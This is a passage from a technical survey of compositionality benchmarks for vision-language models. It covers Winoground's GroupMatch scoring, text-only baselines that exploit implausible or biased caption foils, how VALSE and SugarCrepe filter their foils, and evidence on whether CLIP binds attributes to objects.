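The model picks the right caption for image 1, since 0.30 is higher than 0.28. For image 2 it picks caption 1, which is wrong, since 0.33 is higher than 0.32. It also picks the wrong image for caption 1, since 0.33 is higher than 0.30. So the item fails the text, image and group scores. It passes GroupMatch because the correct pairing has a higher total (0.30 + 0.32 = 0.62) than the swapped pairing (0.28 + 0.33 = 0.61).

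The reason becomes clear if each score is split into parts:

score = average + image term + caption term + match term

The image term is high if an image scores well with both captions, and the caption term is high if a caption scores well with both images. The match term is what remains, and it alone depends on which caption goes with which image. In the example, the parts are:

| | Average | Image term | Caption term | Match term | Score |
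|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s11 (true) | 0.3075 | −0.0175 | +0.0075 | +0.0025 | 0.30 |
| s12 | 0.3075 | −0.0175 | −0.0075 | −0.0025 | 0.28 |
| s21 | 0.3075 | +0.0175 | +0.0075 | −0.0025 | 0.33 |
| s22 (true) | 0.3075 | +0.0175 | −0.0075 | +0.0025 | 0.32 |

Both pairings contain both images and both captions once, so the image and caption terms cancel when the scores are added. Only the match terms are left, and their sum is higher for the true pairing. The match term of the true pairs only has to be positive to pass GroupMatch. It must be larger than the absolute value of the caption term to pass the text score, and larger than the absolute value of the image term to pass the image score. The group score requires both. In the example, the image term is seven times as large as the match term.

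This may also explain why models from 2022 had lower image scores than text scores. The two captions in each Winoground example use the same words, but the two photographs usually differ in many ways, so the image terms are probably larger than the caption terms.

GroupMatch raises results dramatically, but it also raises chance. There are only two ways to pair two images with two captions, so a random scorer passes half the time instead of one sixth. A fairer comparison puts chance at 0 and a perfect score at 100:

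rescaled score = 100 × (score − chance) / (100 − chance)

| Model | Group score | GroupMatch | Group score, rescaled | GroupMatch, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B16 | 7.25 | 60.00 | −11 | 20 |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.25 | 67.00 | −8 | 34 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75 | 91.38 | 64 | 83 |

SigLIP-B16's rise from 10.25 to 67 therefore takes it from slightly below chance to about a third of the way from chance to a perfect score. When Zhu and colleagues also had it choose a caption for each image separately, it was right 62.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the apparent rise comes from no longer requiring the model to get several comparisons right at once.

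GPT-4.1's 91.38 is a GroupMatch score, while the human 85.5 is a group score from people who saw one image and one caption at a time. Zhu and colleagues compare these two different measures when they describe GPT-4.1's result as the first to surpass the human score. Anyone who passes the group score on an item also passes GroupMatch, so the human GroupMatch score must be at least 85.5 and could be much higher.

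### Is it fair to assume a one-to-one pairing?

GroupMatch uses the fact that each caption belongs to exactly one of the two images, which nobody knows in most uses. A person searching for caption 1 in the example would get image 2, even though the sums favour the correct matching. A model's general preference for certain images is therefore a fault in search or caption checking, and the group score rightly penalises it.

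Zhu and colleagues reply that the group score imposes unnecessary constraints and counts some correct pairings as wrong. They also show that training can raise a model's ordinary group score to its original GroupMatch score without using correct answers from the dataset. They take the pairing with the higher total in each item and train the model on these pairings until it reproduces them.

The conversion does not prove much about composition, because by their own calculation it also raises a random guesser's expected group score from 1/6 to 1/2. In a preprint of the paper, Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) were more cautious, writing that there is "nothing wrong" with the group score and calling the gap between the two measures an "arbitrage opportunity".

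A better argument for GroupMatch is that it can distinguish kinds of failure that the group score cannot. Zhu and colleagues tested a CLIP model on WhatsUp, a 2023 benchmark of spatial relations, arranged into groups of two images and two captions. On one part of the benchmark, the group score was 0 for left and right and 3.88 for "on" and "under", so the model seemed to fail about equally at both. The GroupMatch score was 40.78 for left and right, no better than guessing, but 78.64 for "on" and "under". The model had information about "on" and "under", but its preferences for certain images or captions outweighed it. Diwan and colleagues' ambiguous items also favour GroupMatch, since even a perfect judge could fail them when seeing one pair at a time.

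GroupMatch also has a technical weakness, because it depends on the sizes of the four scores, while the group score depends only on their order. Suppose the probabilities of "Yes" are 0.95 and 0.10 for the true pairs and 0.60 and 0.40 for the false ones. The true pairing scores higher if the tester adds the probabilities (1.05 to 1.00) but lower if the tester adds their logarithms, which is equally reasonable.

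### Training on the test items

Test-time matching, the method that gives Zhu and colleagues' paper its title, repeats the conversion in small steps:

1. The model picks the pairing with the higher total in each group.
2. The tester keeps only the groups where the winning margin is large, usually 15% to 30% of them at first.
3. The tester trains the model on those pairings as if they were correct.
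4. The tester lowers the required margin and repeats the process, up to ten times.

The order matters because the most confident choices are more often right, so the model starts with examples that contain fewer errors. SigLIP-B16 rose from 67.0 to 72.5 on Winoground's GroupMatch measure, and scores also rose on ColorSwap, a test of swapped colours. The method also works without paired images. A CLIP model choosing among four captions for each WhatsUp image improved from 30.6% to 56.8%, compared with 25% for guessing.

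These gains show that a model can improve by learning from its own confident answers. But the model was adapted to the test items, so its results should not be listed beside those of models that saw the items only once. The procedure also made some use of the correct answers, because Zhu and colleagues sometimes chose the starting margin based on which value performed better.

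## How can a model pick the right caption without seeing the image?

A blind model, which is given only the two sentences, can still choose well if captions and foils differ in some regular way. They often do, because people write the captions while a program or a language model writes the foils.

One such difference is distributional bias, where certain words occur more often in foils than in captions, or the reverse. Negation foils have this bias if "no" and "not" appear only in them. In ordinary English, such words don't suggest that a sentence is false, so a model can exploit the bias only if it has learned from similar foils.

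A model can exploit plausibility bias without such training. The ARO foil "The grass is eating the horse" is correct English, but a model that has learned about horses and grass from text can reject it without the image. It can also reject "A gray bathtub is looking at a white cat" (ARO) and "Empty zebras" (VL-CheckList) this way. Other foils, such as "Books the looking at people are" (ARO) and "An grouping subduing at a room access" (VL-CheckList), contain grammatical errors that a model can detect without knowledge of the world.

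### Two blind models against 17 CLIP models

In 2023, Hsieh and colleagues measured how much a model could gain from implausible and ungrammatical foils. They used two models that read only text. One, called Vera, estimates how plausible a statement is, and the other scores grammatical correctness. Each simply chose the sentence with the higher score. On nine of ten tasks from CREPE, ARO and VL-CheckList, a blind model beat all 17 CLIP models in the comparison. These are the results (in %) on eight of the ten:

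| Task | Vera | Grammar model | Best CLIP model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREPE, replacements | 43.70 | 18.15 | 27.63 |
| CREPE, swaps | 70.80 | 50.88 | 32.74 |
| CREPE, negation | 66.15 | 9.77 | 31.25 |
| ARO, attributes | 82.59 | 58.38 | 63.37 |
| ARO, word order (COCO) | 59.81 | 74.33 | 44.89 |
| ARO, word order (Flickr30k) | 63.52 | 76.26 | 52.46 |
| VL-CheckList, attributes | 73.99 | 52.35 | 70.41 |
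| VL-CheckList, objects | 82.48 | 57.95 | 87.89 |

The CREPE and word-order tasks offer more than two captions, so chance on them is below 50%. The blind models also won the other two tasks, both on relations, and Vera alone would have won all nine. As expected, the grammar model did best on scrambled captions.

The CLIP models may not have used the same shortcut. They scored lower than the blind models, so they cannot have used it fully, and their low scores still count as failures. The finding mainly casts doubt on high scores. A model that scored 80% on ARO's attribute task might have matched colours to objects, or it might have learned to prefer sensible sentences.

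Generative models are especially exposed, for a reason that Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) set out in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*. Suppose the score is the probability that a model would write the text t for the image i. By Bayes' rule, for a given image,

log P(t | i) = log P(i | t) + log P(t) + constant

The first term on the right measures how well the image fits the sentence. The second measures how common the sentence is, whatever the image shows. If the foil is absurd, the second term favours the caption and may be enough on its own for the model to pick it. Scores of this kind were nearly perfect on ARO.

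The second term can also do harm. In one example, the foil "people are cooking in a kitchen" is a slightly more common sentence than the caption "people are posing in a kitchen". The paper proposes dividing the score by P(t)^α, where α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the preference for common sentences to remove. The tester can estimate P(t) by showing the model images of random noise.

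### When is a pair of sentences fair?

A test is fair in the sense that matters here if no blind model can expect to score above 50%. For two sentences a and b, let p(a, b) be the share of items in which a is the caption and b is the foil. A blind model sees the same two sentences whichever of them is true, so all it can do is adopt a rule for the pair. The best rule is to pick the sentence that is true more often. Summing over all pairs of sentences gives the highest accuracy that any blind model can reach:

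best blind accuracy = Σ max[p(a, b), p(b, a)] = 1/2 + 1/2 Σ |p(a, b) − p(b, a)|

This equals 50% only if every difference is zero, which means that for any two sentences a and b, a must be the true caption with b as its foil as often as the reverse.

Suppose every item in a test uses the sentences "a dog is on a bed" and "a dog is under a bed", and the first is true in 70% of the items. A model that always chooses "on" scores 70%, which matches the formula (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4). Dogs probably lie on beds more often than under them, so a representative sample of photographs would make the test unfair.

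Winoground meets the condition exactly, because each caption is true of one of the item's two images and false of the other. In a test with one image per item, most pairs of sentences occur only once. A model that had memorised the answers would get them all right, so the condition can only sensibly apply to the process that produces the items, which should be equally likely to produce an item and its reverse. Nobody can check this for every possible pair of sentences, so test makers check weaker conditions.

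### Equal word frequencies are not enough

A common weaker condition is that each word should be equally frequent in captions and foils. Every fair test meets this condition, but so do many unfair ones. A foil made by swapping words in the caption always meets it, however absurd the foil is, because it uses the same words. Parcalabescu and colleagues compared word frequencies in VALSE using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no words in common. The divergence was 0.000 for the items that swap the participants of an action, yet GPT-2 chose the caption 76.9% of the time without the image.

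Making replacements in both directions does not solve the problem either. Consider these two items:

- "a man stands on a chair" (caption), "a man stands under a chair" (foil)
- "a cat hides under a bed" (caption), "a cat hides on a bed" (foil)

"On" and "under" each occur once in a caption and once in a foil, but the caption is the likelier sentence both times.

A test can be unfair even if each sentence appears equally often as a caption and as a foil. Suppose the items are split equally among three pairings of caption and foil: "a red cup" with "a blue cup", "a blue cup" with "a green cup", and "a green cup" with "a red cup". Each phrase is true as often as it is false, but a model that has learned the three pairings always gets the answer right without the image. A model that gives each phrase a fixed score would get at most two of the three pairings right, because it cannot rank red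 above blue, blue above green and green above red all at once.

Unequal word frequencies do not always help a blind model. GPT-2 scored 51.9% on VALSE's plurality items, where the divergence was 0.766, but 80.7% on a sample from FOIL it!, where the divergence was only 0.425. GPT-2 was not trained on either set, so it could not have learned which words tend to appear in the foils.

### How VALSE filters its foils

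Parcalabescu and colleagues went further than balancing words. Their full procedure has five steps, though not every part of the benchmark goes through all of them:

1. **Propose.** A language model suggests the replacement, so that the foil stays likely. For prepositions, the tester hides the original and lets SpanBERT, a model that fills gaps in text, suggest one to three words. For verbs, a similar model called BERT makes suggestions, and the tester accepts only verbs that the source collection also uses in captions.
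2. **Check the grammar.** An automatic scorer called GRUEN rates each foil for grammar, and the tester discards those below 0.8.
3. **Check for entailment.** Another language model judges whether the foil follows from the caption. If it does, the foil is true of the image too.
4. **Balance.** For each item in which one preposition replaces another, the tester looks for an item with the opposite replacement.
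5. **Ask people.** Three annotators see the image and both sentences, and at least two must say that only the caption fits.

The third step labels each foil as entailed by the caption, contradicting it, or neutral. If the caption is "A mother scolds her son", then "A mother talks to her son" is entailed, so it can't serve as a foil. "A mother encourages her son" contradicts the caption. "A mother camps with her son" is neutral, so someone has to look at the picture. In a check of 30 preposition foils, only two labels were wrong. For plurals, a third of the "entailed" labels were wrong but none of the "contradiction" labels were, and Parcalabescu and colleagues kept only contradictions for both plurals and prepositions. For actions, up to 97.1% of the "entailed" labels were wrong. The filter would have discarded many good foils, so they dropped it and relied on the annotators.

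Fixing one problem with plurals can create another. Changing "some flowers" to "a flower" does not make a caption false, because a vase with several flowers contains a flower, so the foil has to say something like "exactly one flower". But if "exactly one" appeared only in foils, a model could use the phrase to identify them without seeing the image. Parcalabescu and colleagues therefore added such phrases to the true captions too, even though this produced odd sentences such as "Two young men playing frisbee at night on exactly one sports field".

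In the last step, three annotators had to say which sentence fit each picture. 87.7% of the items passed, and all three annotators agreed on 73.6%. This step catches foils that happen to be true, but it removes few implausible ones, because a foil like "A ball throws a tennis player" (from VALSE) is easy to reject. Items with swapped participants passed more often than average (91.1%), although GPT-2 could solve most of them without the image. On most other parts of VALSE, GPT-1 and GPT-2 scored close to 50%, though prepositions were among the exceptions.

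### How SugarCrepe balances its foils

Hsieh and colleagues told ChatGPT to avoid errors of grammar and logic when it wrote SugarCrepe's foils. A person compared 100 of the resulting swap foils with swap foils made by the older rules, and judged that the new ones made more sense in 68 cases and less in 4.

The final stage, adversarial refinement, removes what Vera and the grammar model can still detect:

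1. For each item, compute two gaps: g₁ is Vera's score for the caption minus its score for the foil, and g₂ is the same difference for the grammar model. Both lie between −1 and 1.
2. Treat the two gaps as coordinates and divide the square that they span into a grid of 100 × 100 cells.
3. Pair each cell with the one directly opposite it through the centre, where both gaps have the reverse sign.
4. Keep every item in the emptier cell of each pair, and an equal number of randomly chosen items from the fuller one.

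Suppose 40 items have gaps near (0.03, −0.05) and 25 have gaps near (−0.03, 0.05). The algorithm keeps 25 of each. For every remaining item on which Vera scores the caption higher, there is one on which it scores the foil higher by about the same amount. If the opposite cell is empty, the algorithm discards the whole group.

The grid has to cover both scores at once. If half the items had gaps of 0.2 and −0.1, and the other half −0.1 and 0.2, each model would score the caption higher half the time, so neither would look useful alone. But the two gaps would always sum to 0.1, so a blind model that added the scores would get every item right. The grid prevents this because the opposite cells are empty. In effect, it enforces the fairness condition for any blind model that uses only these two scores.

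The procedure reduced both models to about chance on the finished benchmark. Vera scored between 49.2% and 49.6% on each of the seven foil types, and the grammar model scored 50.0% on all of them. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that they dealt with only two biases and that a model might exploit others.

### What balancing leaves behind

It turned out that other models could. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, gave SugarCrepe's sentences to stronger text-only models. One was LLaMA2-13B, a general language model from 2023. They added up the log-probabilities of all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each sentence and chose the sentence with the higher total. In a second version, they divided the total by the number of tokens. They also trained models called BlindCap on image captions, then trained them further on captions from COCO,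 the collection from which SugarCrepe takes its true captions. These are the results (in %) on six of the seven foil types, with CLIP for comparison:

| Foil type | CLIP | LLaMA2, total | LLaMA2, per token | BlindCap with COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add object | 77.2 | 92.0 | 16.3 | 97.8 |
| Add attribute | 68.2 | 93.6 | 51.6 | 99.3 |
| Replace object | 90.9 | 46.3 | 43.2 | 71.6 |
| Replace attribute | 80.0 | 59.0 | 55.3 | 74.0 |
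| Swap objects | 61.4 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 74.4 |
| Swap attributes | 64.0 | 69.5 | 71.5 | 78.4 |
| Average of all seven | 72.9 | 70.9 | 52.5 | 82.4 |

Foils that add words to the correct caption show a length bias, since every extra token lowers the total log-probability. Dividing by the number of tokens removes the correct caption's advantage, and reverses it when the foil adds an object.

Length explains only part of BlindCap's success. Without the two addition types, it still averages 76.0%, compared with 73.1% for CLIP. It also beats CLIP on both kinds of swap, where the caption and foil have nearly the same words and length. Many of the swaps that ChatGPT wrote must therefore still be less natural than the originals. The extra training on COCO raised BlindCap's average from 79.0% to 82.4%. Udandarao and colleagues call this COCO bias, meaning that familiarity with COCO captions helps a model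 recognise the true ones. CLIP's best result, 90.9% on replaced objects, is well above every blind score, so it is the hardest to explain by the text alone.

Udandarao and colleagues also tested the grammar model that Hsieh and colleagues had used for balancing, along with two models of the same architecture trained to recognise paraphrases instead of grammatical errors. The grammar model averaged 52.7%, and the paraphrase models 67.8% and 68.5%. Flan-T5-XL, a larger language model, reached 79.5%. Udandarao and colleagues conclude from such results that another model will always find what a filter missed. This describes filtering with one or two models well, but it is too strong as a general claim, since a perfectly symmetric test would leave nothing to find.

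*Whispers from the Neighbors* (2026), a later study of image search, probably agrees with Udandarao and colleagues, though its results seem to contradict theirs. It reports that GPT-2 Large scored 97.4% and 98.4% on ARO's two word-order tasks but only 44.4% on SugarCrepe. It therefore treats SugarCrepe as the only compositional benchmark it used that gives any evidence about grounding. However, Udandarao and colleagues average over foil types, while *Whispers from the Neighbors* averages over items, and added objects alone make up more than a quarter of the items. Weighted by items, LLaMA2's per-token results come to 44.9%, almost the same as GPT-2 Large's 44.4%.

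An average near 50% can thus hide strong biases in opposite directions. Accuracy far below chance is as exploitable as accuracy far above it. LLaMA2's accuracy on added objects is 16.3%, so choosing the sentence with the lower score per token would be right 83.7% of the time.

Newer benchmarks use more blind models. For SCoDA, *Where Does Composition Break?* first compares the log-probabilities of caption and foil, averaged over two language models, and keeps object and attribute foils only if the difference is at most 5. That still allows one sentence to be about 150 times as probable as the other, so a second stage repeatedly removes the items that contribute most to the success of three blind models: Vera, a grammar model and GPT-2 Large. Before this stage, GPT-2 Large preferred the caption in up to 75% of cases. Afterwards, all three models were close to 50%, but only 27% to 45% of the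 full captions remained. Because the same three models were used for the balancing, their final scores confirm that the procedure worked as intended but are little evidence of how a different model would score.

### Training a blind model on the test

The blind models in these SugarCrepe and SCoDA results all apply knowledge learned outside the benchmarks, so they are poorly suited to finding distributional bias. For example, if ChatGPT often added robots to its foils, a language model would have no basis for treating robots as a sign of a foil until it was given some of the answers.

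Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts*. The tester divides the test into five parts, trains a text-only model on the wording and correct answers of four, and tests it on the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives every item a blind score from a model that was not trained on that item's answer.

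They applied the method to visual questions, not caption foils, but the results show what testing only an untrained model without images can miss. Before training, the language model Qwen2-7B answered 25.5% of the multiple-choice questions in VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, and 24.2% of those in MMStar, whose makers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could answer. The two tests therefore looked about equally hard to answer without visual input, but after training, the model reached 39.1% on VSI-Bench and only 29.5% on MMStar. On MMMU, a set of questions that require expert knowledge, training brought almost no gain, yet GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. It apparently relied on general knowledge, which corresponds to plausibility bias in a foil test. A thorough check therefore needs both a strong untrained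 model and a trained one.

For captions, Madhyastha and colleagues had already shown that a model can solve FOIL it! largely without the image. Brown and colleagues point out that a low score from a model trained on the text alone doesn't guarantee that the captions are free of clues, because a stronger model might learn more from the same text. They also recommend repeating the check after each round of removals, since removing some items can make others predictable.

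### Building symmetry into the test

Designing a test to meet the fairness condition is safer than filtering one until it seems to. Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking captions and foils from the same source, using several foils per image, and asking models to match several images and captions at once. Using several foils lowers the chance level but does not remove bias. ARO's word-order tasks already have several foils per image, and GPT-2 Large still solved nearly all of them.

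The third suggestion is much stronger if every caption in a group is true of one image and false of another, as in Winoground. Each caption is then right as often as it is wrong, however plausible it sounds. But pictures that match absurd captions are hard to find, so testers increasingly generate them, which can introduce another shortcut. If one image is a photograph with a caption written by a person, and the other image and its caption are both generated, a model could in principle pair them by whether they seem natural or artificial, without working out what either picture shows.

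## Can models tell which attribute belongs to which object?

Suppose a picture shows a red cube and a blue sphere. The caption "a red cube and a blue sphere" is true and the foil "a blue cube and a red sphere" is false, but both mention the same colours and shapes. To tell them apart, a model must match each colour to the right shape, which is called binding.

*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) distinguishes two abilities that are easy to confuse in a foil test. A model has concept recognition if it scores the colours and shapes in the picture above those that are absent. It has object recognition if it scores the combinations of colour and shape in the picture above all other combinations. A model with perfect concept recognition may still accept "a blue cube" as a description of any picture that contains a cube and something blue.

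### Why adding up words loses the pairing

The simplest possible text encoder gives each word a vector and adds the vectors up. Leaving out "a" and "and", the caption and the foil become

t₁ = red + cube + blue + sphere

t₂ = blue + cube + red + sphere

The order of addition makes no difference, so t₁ = t₂. Both text vectors therefore have the same dot product and cosine similarity with any image vector v, so even a perfect image encoder could not help. Adding a vector for each word's position would not help either, because both sums would still contain the same word and position vectors. Researchers call such a model a bag of words.

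Models detect a replaced word much more easily. If the foil replaces "red" with "green", the text vector changes by green − red. The model scores the correct caption higher as long as the image vector lies closer to "red" than to "green" (ignoring small differences in length), and red anywhere in the picture is enough for that.

Multiplication can preserve the pairing. Suppose the encoder also adds the product of each colour vector with its shape vector, multiplied component by component (written ∘). The products for the caption and the foil then differ by

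(red ∘ cube + blue ∘ sphere) − (blue ∘ cube + red ∘ sphere) = (red − blue) ∘ (cube − sphere)

This is not zero if the colours and the shapes differ in at least one shared component. A single vector can therefore record which colour goes with which shape, provided the encoder does more than add vectors. CLIP's text encoder is a transformer, in which each word affects how the network represents later words, so its design does not force it to treat a caption as a bag of words. Experiments are needed to show whether it does so in practice.

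### ARO

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order) in 2022 to answer that question on a large scale. It has four tasks. The results are in %:

| Task | Items | Chance | CLIP | BLIP | X-VLM | FLAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 28,748 | 50 | 62 | 88 | 87 | 73 |
| Relations | 23,937 | 50 | 59 | 59 | 73 | 24 |
| Word order (COCO) | not given | 20 | 46.0 | 32.1 | 36.2 | 3.9 |
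| Word order (Flickr30k) | not given | 20 | 59.5 | 36.9 | 47.3 | 12.9 |

For the attribute task, a program picked two objects with different attributes from a Visual Genome photograph and filled in a template to produce captions such as "the crouched cat and the open door". The foil swapped the attributes to give "the open cat and the crouched door". Each object had to span at least a quarter of the picture's width and height, and the program cropped the picture to the two objects, so small objects and clutter are unlikely to explain CLIP's score of 62%.

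The relation task reverses roles, as in the horse and grass example. Its average gives each of 48 relations equal weight. Hsieh and colleagues later measured only 51.1% for the same version of CLIP, probably because they weighted each item equally instead, and about two thirds of the items concern left and right.

In the word-order tasks, the model must pick the true caption over four scrambled versions of it. CLIP did best of the four models on these tasks, and FLAVA scored below chance. CLIP did worst on attributes, however, so preferring well-formed captions is evidently a different skill from binding.

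The blind models showed that all four tasks can be solved at least partly from text. Vera, which sees only text, scored 82.6% on attributes and 61.7% on relations. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that BLIP and X-VLM "perform remarkably well" on attributes, but the two models scored only about five points higher than Vera. CLIP's result is less doubtful, because it did badly even though the wording contained clues to the right answer.

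Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that a model can train on hundreds of millions of captions without learning binding because the training task rarely requires it. CLIP, for example, can usually match the images and captions in a batch without it. To test this on the image side, they cut each picture into nine pieces and rearranged them. BLIP still ranked a correct caption first for 59.4% of the COCO images, down from 81.4%, and CLIP for 28.4%, down from 50.3%. Despite these large losses, the scores remain far above chance, so training does little to make a model learn how the parts fit together.

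Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) add in *No Hard Negatives Required* that long captions make the problem worse. A long caption mentions so many things that probably only one picture in the batch contains them all. A short phrase like "a red couch" is harder to match, because another picture may well contain a couch and something else that is red. They therefore trained SigLIP on short phrases taken from the captions, and report state-of-the-art results on SugarCrepe.

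### Replaced and swapped attributes in SugarCrepe

SugarCrepe has both replaced and swapped attributes, so it allows a direct comparison. Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 CLIP models in 2023. These are five of them, with humans for comparison:

| | Training pairs | Replaced (%) | Swapped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | | 99 | 100 |
| OpenAI ViT-B-32 | 400 million | 80.1 | 64.0 |
| OpenAI ViT-L-14 | 400 million | 79.2 | 62.3 |
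| LAION ViT-bigG-14 | 2 billion | 88.1 | 74.9 |
| DataComp small | 13 million | 56.9 | 50.0 |
| DataComp xlarge | 13 billion | 84.5 | 66.8 |

Fifteen of the 17 models scored between 79% and 88% on replaced attributes. On swapped attributes, 14 scored between 62% and 75%, and the three smaller DataComp models scored between 50% and 58%. Larger models did not always score higher. OpenAI's ViT-L-14 has nearly three times as many parameters as its ViT-B-32 but scored slightly lower on both tests.

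The algebra predicts the gap between the columns, but a pure bag-of-words model would score no better than chance on swaps, and most of these models did better. They may bind attributes to objects to some extent, or they may give the more natural sentence a higher score. BlindCap, a text-only model trained on captions, reached 78.4% on the same swaps, more than any of the 17 CLIP models, so the 74.9% is weak evidence of binding.

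Artificial scenes help separate the two explanations, because a blue cube is as natural as a red one. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested CLIP on swapped captions for such scenes. CLIP scored 58% on CLEVR, which contains computer-generated pictures of simple coloured shapes, and 50% on PUG:SPARE, their own set of computer-generated animals. They made PUG:SPARE because an earlier version always put certain attributes on the left and others on the right, which a model could have used as a clue.

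A model that treats a caption as a bag of words can even give the less natural caption a higher score. Pham and colleagues describe an experiment in which CLIP matched a picture of an eggplant and a lemon to "a purple lemon" rather than "a yellow lemon". The likely reason is that "purple" matches the eggplant, while "yellow" adds little to "lemon".

### Cola and ColorSwap

Cola, which Ray and colleagues published in 2023, tests binding by having the model choose between images instead of captions. As Hsieh and colleagues describe it, the model gets one caption and two pictures that contain the same objects and attributes in different combinations. A model that can't see the pictures can therefore only guess. But suitable pairs of pictures are rare, and Cola has only 210 items, so random guessing would score between about 43% and 57% in 95% of attempts.

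ColorSwap (2024) uses Winoground's format of two images and two captions, but its captions differ only in which object has which colour. Zhu and colleagues reported these results in 2025. The last two columns put chance at 0 and a perfect score at 100:

| | Group score | GroupMatch | Group score, rescaled | GroupMatch, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 16.67 | 50.00 | 0 | 0 |
| SigLIP-B16 | 30.33 | 88.00 | 16 | 76 |
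| GPT-4.1 | 91.08 | 97.42 | 89 | 95 |

A pure bag-of-words model would give both captions the same score for any image, so SigLIP-B16 cannot be one. Its GroupMatch score suggests that it retains much more information about attribute-object pairings than its group score indicates.

### Where does the pairing get lost?

A dual encoder could lose the pairing between attributes and objects when it turns the image into a vector, when it turns the caption into a vector, or when it compares the two.

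Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, argue that the problem lies in the text encoder. They froze several text encoders and trained a language model, T5-large, to reconstruct captions from the encoders' output vectors alone. They reasoned that if this decoder could not recover a detail, a vision-language model probably could not use it either. They then tested the decoder on 18,100 short descriptions with randomly matched nouns, so that it could not guess the wording from common sense. The table shows the percentage of descriptions it reproduced exactly. SBERT is a sentence encoder trained only on text.

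| Type of text | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | SBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cat | 3.0 | 33.0 | 54.0 |
| an orange cat | 38.2 | 81.8 | 91.8 |
| a cat and a dog | 13.4 | 48.4 | 56.0 |
| an orange cat and a brown dog | 17.8 | 23.6 | 32.8 |

The larger CLIP model's score falls from 81.8% for one object with a colour to 23.6% for two, and Kamath and colleagues found that the decoder often attached attributes to the wrong nouns. A single vector can hold such texts. When the researchers trained an encoder specifically to make its captions recoverable, the decoder reproduced 92.9% of the descriptions, though this encoder's vectors were somewhat longer than CLIP's.

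However, exact reproduction is a poor measure of binding. For the smaller CLIP model, the decoder did worse on "a cat" than on "an orange cat and a brown dog", because it tended to add details to very short texts, turning "a tarantula" into "a tarantula in a hand". Kamath and colleagues also collected 600 pairs of photographs and found that models did badly on the properties the decoder could not recover. But the two captions in each pair differ by only one word, so they do not test swapped attributes.

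Koishigarina and colleagues reach a different conclusion with a less demanding test. Instead of reconstructing the whole caption, they trained a simple linear classifier for each object, for example one that reads the colour of the cube from CLIP's vector. They did this separately for image vectors and text vectors. These are their results (in %) for scenes with two objects:

| | Chance | CLEVR | PUG:SPARE |
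|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute read from the image vector | 12.5 | 96 | 95 |
| Attribute read from the text vector | 12.5 | 100 | 100 |
| CLIP's choice between caption and foil | 50 | 58 | 50 |
| The same choice after a linear correction | 50 | 95 | 94 |

The first two rows are weaker evidence than they look. A classifier that can detect which two colours are present, but not which belongs to the cube, would be right half the time by chance. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to recognise attributes without linking them to objects, and the classifiers still reached 66% on images and 85% on text. In a similar test, Uselis and colleagues could identify objects from the vectors of untrained networks 71% of the time for images and 60% for text. CLIP's vectors do better than all of these, but some of the pairing can be recovered even from an untrained network.

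The linear correction is stronger evidence. Koishigarina and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and multiplied each text vector by a matrix A before comparing it with the image vector. They trained A on true captions and swapped foils, similar to the data Yuksekgonul and colleagues had used to retrain CLIP as NegCLIP. This could not work if CLIP's text encoder were a bag of words, because a caption and its swapped foil would have the same vector, and multiplying by A would keep them identical. The image vectors must also contain the pairing, because otherwise the corrected text vectors would have nothing to match. The two encoders apparently record the pairing in different directions. On CLEVR, the cosine similarity between the classifiers' weights for images and for text was 0.20 before the correction and 0.75 after it.

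The correction helps less on photographs. Accuracy rose from 63% to 69% on ARO's attributes. On SugarCrepe's swaps, it rose from 62% to 74% when the training captions came from COCO, as SugarCrepe's own do, but only to 68% when they came from another collection. The evidence that the comparison causes the errors is therefore much stronger for simple artificial scenes than for photographs.

*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) had also tested CLIP on artificial two-object scenes, with less encouraging results. Koishigarina and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier test requiring models to handle new pairs of attribute and object as well as to bind. Their own test scenes were new, but a classifier for the colour of cubes can only name colours it has seen on cubes, so the individual pairs cannot have been new to it.

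The image encoder seems to lose information in crowded scenes. As Koishigarina and colleagues added objects, the classifiers' accuracy on image vectors fell from about 90% to about 60%, while accuracy on text vectors stayed above 80%. Pham and colleagues argue that pooling, the step that condenses an image or caption into one vector, causes "a complete loss" of the links between attributes and nouns. The results for two objects contradict this, and the evidence better fits a partial loss that grows with the number of objects.

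### A rule or a list?

Uselis and colleagues try to explain why both vectors can contain the pairing and still fail to match. They found that CLIP's vector for a scene is close to a sum of one vector per object:

scene ≈ u(red cube) + u(blue sphere)

On PUG:SPARE, sums of object vectors accounted for 75% to 84% of the variation in image vectors, depending on how Uselis and colleagues estimated the object vectors. For text vectors, the sums accounted for 90% to 92%. Unlike a sum of word vectors, a sum of object vectors changes when the objects swap colours, so a classifier can recover which colour belongs to which object. Uselis and colleagues could also edit a scene by subtracting one object's vector and adding another's.

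They argue that the problem lies in how CLIP gets from "red" and "cube" to u(red cube). They trained small networks to predict CLIP's vectors from a list of each object's attributes, then tested them on objects with new combinations of attributes. The predicted vectors usually contained the right individual attributes, with over 80% accuracy once the networks had seen enough combinations. But for CLIP's image vectors, the right combinations could be recovered at most 20% of the time. CLIP seems to have learned something closer to a list of combinations than a rule for making them. If each encoder has its own list, there is no particular reason to expect their vectors for an unfamiliar combination to match.

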